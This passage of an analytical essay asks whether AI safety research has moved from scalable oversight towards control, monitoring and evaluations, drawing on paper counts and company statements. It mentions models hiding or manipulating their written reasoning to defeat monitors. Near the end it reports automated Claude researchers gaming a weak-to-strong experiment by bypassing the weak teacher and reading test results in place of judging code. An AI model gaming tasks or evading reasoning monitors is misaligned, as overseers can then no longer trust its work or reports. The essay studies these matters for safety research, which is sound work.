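### Slower growth than other agendas

Oversight could have grown and still lost ground. Suppose that 40 of the 370 safety papers in 2024 were about oversight, and 70 of the 999 in 2026. The totals are real and the oversight figures are invented. Researchers would have published 75% more oversight papers, but the total grew by 170%, so

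new share = 10.8% × 1.75 ÷ 2.70 = 7.0%.

Oversight would have needed 108 papers in 2026 to keep its original share. (The real gap between the years is larger than these totals suggest, because the 2026 figure doesn't include NeurIPS.)

The same thing can happen inside a company. In its August 2024 update, Google DeepMind reported that its AGI safety teams had grown by 39% in the previous year and by 37% so far that year, a combined 90%. It put their size at 30 to 50 people, depending on where one draws the boundaries. If they had 40 people by then, they had started with about 21. An oversight team that stayed at six people would have fallen from 29% of the staff to 15%.

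There is some evidence that other agendas grew faster than the field. Interpretability preprints in the genealogy rose from 257 in 2024 to 657 in 2025 (156%), while its combined safety corpus grew by 74%. If the combined corpus includes all the interpretability papers, the rest of it grew by only 63%. In that case, the average agenda outside interpretability lost share that year, and oversight would have had to grow faster than that average to keep its share.

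Slower growth in oversight research best explains the evidence for a shift. It accounts for the new oversight teams and the rising number of safety papers, as well as the impression that attention went elsewhere. There is no yearly count of oversight work under a fixed definition, so the size of any decline is a guess.

### New names for the same work

Work can also seem to disappear when researchers rename it. DeepMind, for example, adopted the term "amplified oversight" without changing the subject of the work. In the 2024 update, the team explained that it wanted to avoid suggesting that oversight must scale to large numbers of situations, as monitoring does.

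Other cases are harder to classify because work under a new name may be old, new or both. The table compares the narrow definition of oversight with how several teams and projects describe their work.

| Team or project | Stated aim | Fits the narrow definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, amplified oversight | Help weak overseers train strong systems | Yes |
| Anthropic, automated researchers (April 2026) | Find better ways for weak models to supervise strong ones | Yes |
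| Anthropic, automated researchers (August 2026) | Fix failures that benchmarks can measure | No |
| OpenAI, Alignment Oversight | Supervise, constrain and correct AI systems | Partly |
| OpenAI, CoT Monitorability | Find out whether people can rely on models' written reasoning | Partly |
| OpenAI, Alignment Science | Make models follow intent and report honestly | Mostly not |

Anthropic's two projects show why the label "automated alignment research" isn't enough to tell whether the field moved away from oversight. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an April experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better methods of weak-to-strong supervision. Anthropic presents the work as scalable oversight, and the experiment used the same score as Burns and colleagues, the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers.

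Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work. The best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, but it did not produce a statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. The result is impressive for a small benchmark with a clear score, but it doesn't yet solve oversight for commercial models.

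The August project used automated researchers to work on failures that benchmarks can measure, such as deception and jailbreaks. In its technical report, Anthropic contrasts these with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight. The shorter announcement says the project builds on the April experiment. A reader who saw only that sentence, or only the word "automated", could easily classify both projects as oversight research.

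Monitoring a model's written reasoning is a borderline case. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* says the team studies whether that reasoning is monitorable enough "to support scalable oversight", which is good evidence that some people who do this work consider it part of oversight. But the team's monitors already check for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training runs, and a control researcher could reasonably count the same work as control.

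Counting reasoning monitoring as oversight, or leaving it out, can change the measured share by about as much as a real shift in research would. In the 2025 Shallow Review, oversight makes up 3.9% of listings if it includes related works filed elsewhere, and about 6% if it also includes reasoning monitoring. If researchers did the same work in two years but stopped calling monitoring "oversight" in the second, oversight research would appear to have fallen by about a third.

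Some company statements are too vague to classify. OpenAI says it devotes much of its internal alignment effort to "scalable methods", which could mean oversight or just methods that improve with more computing power. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* lists supervising and controlling AI in highly complex situations as one of the team's aims, but doesn't separate supervision from control.

### Absorption into ordinary training

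A safety topic can leave the safety literature when its methods become widely used, as happened with RLHF. The genealogy's search for RLHF and closely related methods found 25 preprints in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, a 71-fold increase, while the combined safety corpus grew elevenfold. The genealogy lists no separate milestones after 2017 for reward modelling, RLHF's forerunner. Companies came to use its methods to train every commercial language model, and most people who use them now would not call themselves safety researchers.

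Under the broad definition, a count of safety papers could show oversight research shrinking even as the use of its best-known method, RLHF, grew rapidly. Pachocki cites RLHF as a leading example of alignment progress closely tied to general progress in AI.

The timing doesn't fit a shift after 2024, though, because most of the change had happened by then. RLHF preprints were equal to 7% of the combined corpus in 2021, 31% in 2023, 46% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. (These are ratios rather than shares, because many RLHF papers are outside the safety corpus.) From 2024 to 2025, RLHF preprints grew by 76% and the safety corpus by 74%. If this measure is any guide, effort on oversight, broadly defined, roughly kept up with the field over that period.

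The 71-fold figure reflects real growth in work on training with preferences, but it doesn't measure the growth of a single method. Besides RLHF by name, the search covers reward models and preference optimization (a family of simpler alternatives to RLHF), so some of the growth comes from new techniques.

Absorption has hardly begun for oversight in the narrow sense. Pachocki writes that AI systems usually do the judging when OpenAI rewards a model for following its written principles, so models already supervise other models during ordinary training. In an interview recorded in June 2026 for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Irving said the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some version of scalable oversight, along with character training and a lot of monitoring.

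This is compatible with Bodkin and colleagues' finding that no frontier lab has documented using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Having one model grade another is looser than a debate in which each side must answer the other's objections. If companies do adopt debate, paper counts could change as they did for RLHF, because papers on making debate cheaper or faster would start to look like ordinary engineering.

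### Why 39% and 7% are not a trend

The two best-known percentages do not show a collapse in oversight research, because they cover different topics, different sets of papers and overlapping periods. Delaney and colleagues found that 39% of company safety papers up to mid-2024 were about human feedback. In the conference project, 7% of safety papers from 2019 to 2026 were about scalable oversight.

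But the 39% includes RLHF, while the conference project counts alignment training separately. Adding the two conference categories gives 26.7%, which removes most of the apparent fall. The remaining 12 points could easily come from differences in who wrote the papers. Three companies that sell chatbots have reason to study human feedback, and most conference papers come from universities.

The periods also overlap, since the conference data starts three years before the company data and covers the same years. The company count ends in July 2024, two months after OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, so it covers the team's entire existence but almost none of the period after it closed.

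Both numbers could arise even if nothing changed over time. Suppose that every year companies devote 5% of their safety papers to narrow oversight and 34% to ordinary human feedback, while conference authors devote 7% to narrow oversight and 20% to alignment training. A researcher who counted both categories at the companies would get 39%, and one who counted only narrow oversight at the conferences would get 7%. The companies' figure would be more than five times as high, even though they devote a slightly smaller share of their papers to narrow oversight.

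A valid comparison over time would require applying the same definition to the same group of researchers each year. The conference project could provide this, since it classified every paper the same way.

### Whether effort should move

Some researchers think effort should move towards work that is useful sooner. Shah and Farquhar write that their team made monitoring a priority a couple of years ago because it seemed plausible that companies would soon need it. The team used to avoid working on Gemini's day-to-day problems because it considered them time-consuming and a poor guide to future risks. It has changed its mind, partly because it now expects AI systems that greatly speed up AI research to resemble current models. If they do, progress on current models has a good chance of carrying over to them. If AI progress is fast, methods that take many more years to develop may arrive too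 late.

Pachocki argues that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model's training will carry over to new situations, and that nobody is likely to have one soon without help from more powerful AI. He concludes that being able to test whether alignment worked is arguably more important at present than the alignment techniques themselves. This favours evaluations and monitoring. But he also reports that OpenAI's main tool for this, reading models' written reasoning, is becoming less reliable as models get better at manipulating their reasoning and at working without writing it down.

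Irving draws the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance. All of the companies' evidence comes from models that are still below human level in many ways, and he doubts that good behaviour will carry over to models that aren't. He gives the example of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. When the researchers also trained it to write poetry, it would write horribly racist poems. On this view, watching current models closely can't replace a way to supervise much stronger ones. UK AISI likewise based its alignment agenda on the judgement that no known technical safeguard is reliable for systems beyond human-level AI.

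Readers of the 2024 Shallow Review had a blunter version of this argument. One called the turn towards control "giving up", arguing that nobody can control something smarter that wants to be free. Another replied that control widens the safety margin by giving people a chance to catch a model that is only just capable of causing serious harm, and that it lets them get useful work out of more capable models, including work on alignment.

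The reply makes a persuasive case for doing some control research, but a less persuasive one for moving people away from oversight, because the extra time is valuable only if someone uses it to solve the harder problem. The disagreement is about how long control will keep working and how soon oversight could be ready, and nobody has good estimates of either.

The results of oversight research so far could lead a funder to back something more tractable, though Irving sees them as a reason to hire more theorists. He told 80,000 Hours that no current method definitely works at scale. One unsolved problem is obfuscated arguments, which first appeared years ago in experiments at OpenAI where people debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Debaters could win with a complicated false argument whose flaw neither side could locate. The researchers had quickly fixed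 several earlier problems but couldn't fix this one, and Irving says there is still no good solution. Today's models also can't debate for more than a couple of turns before their accuracy drops sharply.

Irving also thinks that companies are badly placed to make this choice. Resolution's launch announcement argues that safety research at AI companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical, and that people who join to try something else get drawn into urgent work on current systems. *Reflections on AISI* attributes the narrow range to culture, groupthink and companies' natural advantage in research that needs the most powerful models. Irving was raising money for an alternative when he wrote this, so some scepticism is reasonable. But Google DeepMind's account of its shift to production work fits his description quite well, even though the company has kept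 its oversight team.

Shah and Farquhar say that alignment evaluation projects are usually either important or tractable, but not both. Automated audits are easy to run, but it isn't clear that they matter for the most serious risks. A test that could reliably catch a deceptive model would matter enormously, but it seems close to impossible to build. An oversight researcher who moves to evaluations could therefore be exchanging one very hard problem for another, or for an easier one that matters less.

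AI agents may change the balance of research between agendas even if the number of people working on each stays the same. Anthropic argued in its August report that automated research is comparatively safe on measurable failures, because a benchmark can show whether a fix works, while on tasks like oversight a mistaken human judgement can let errors through. If companies follow this reasoning, they will automate benchmark-driven work first, and its share of total output will rise.

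That would also give them more AI-written research to check. In the April experiment, one copy of Claude found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it bypassed the weak teacher and had the strong model pick that answer. Another was supposed to judge code, but ran it against some tests and read off the results. The researchers caught both and disqualified the entries.
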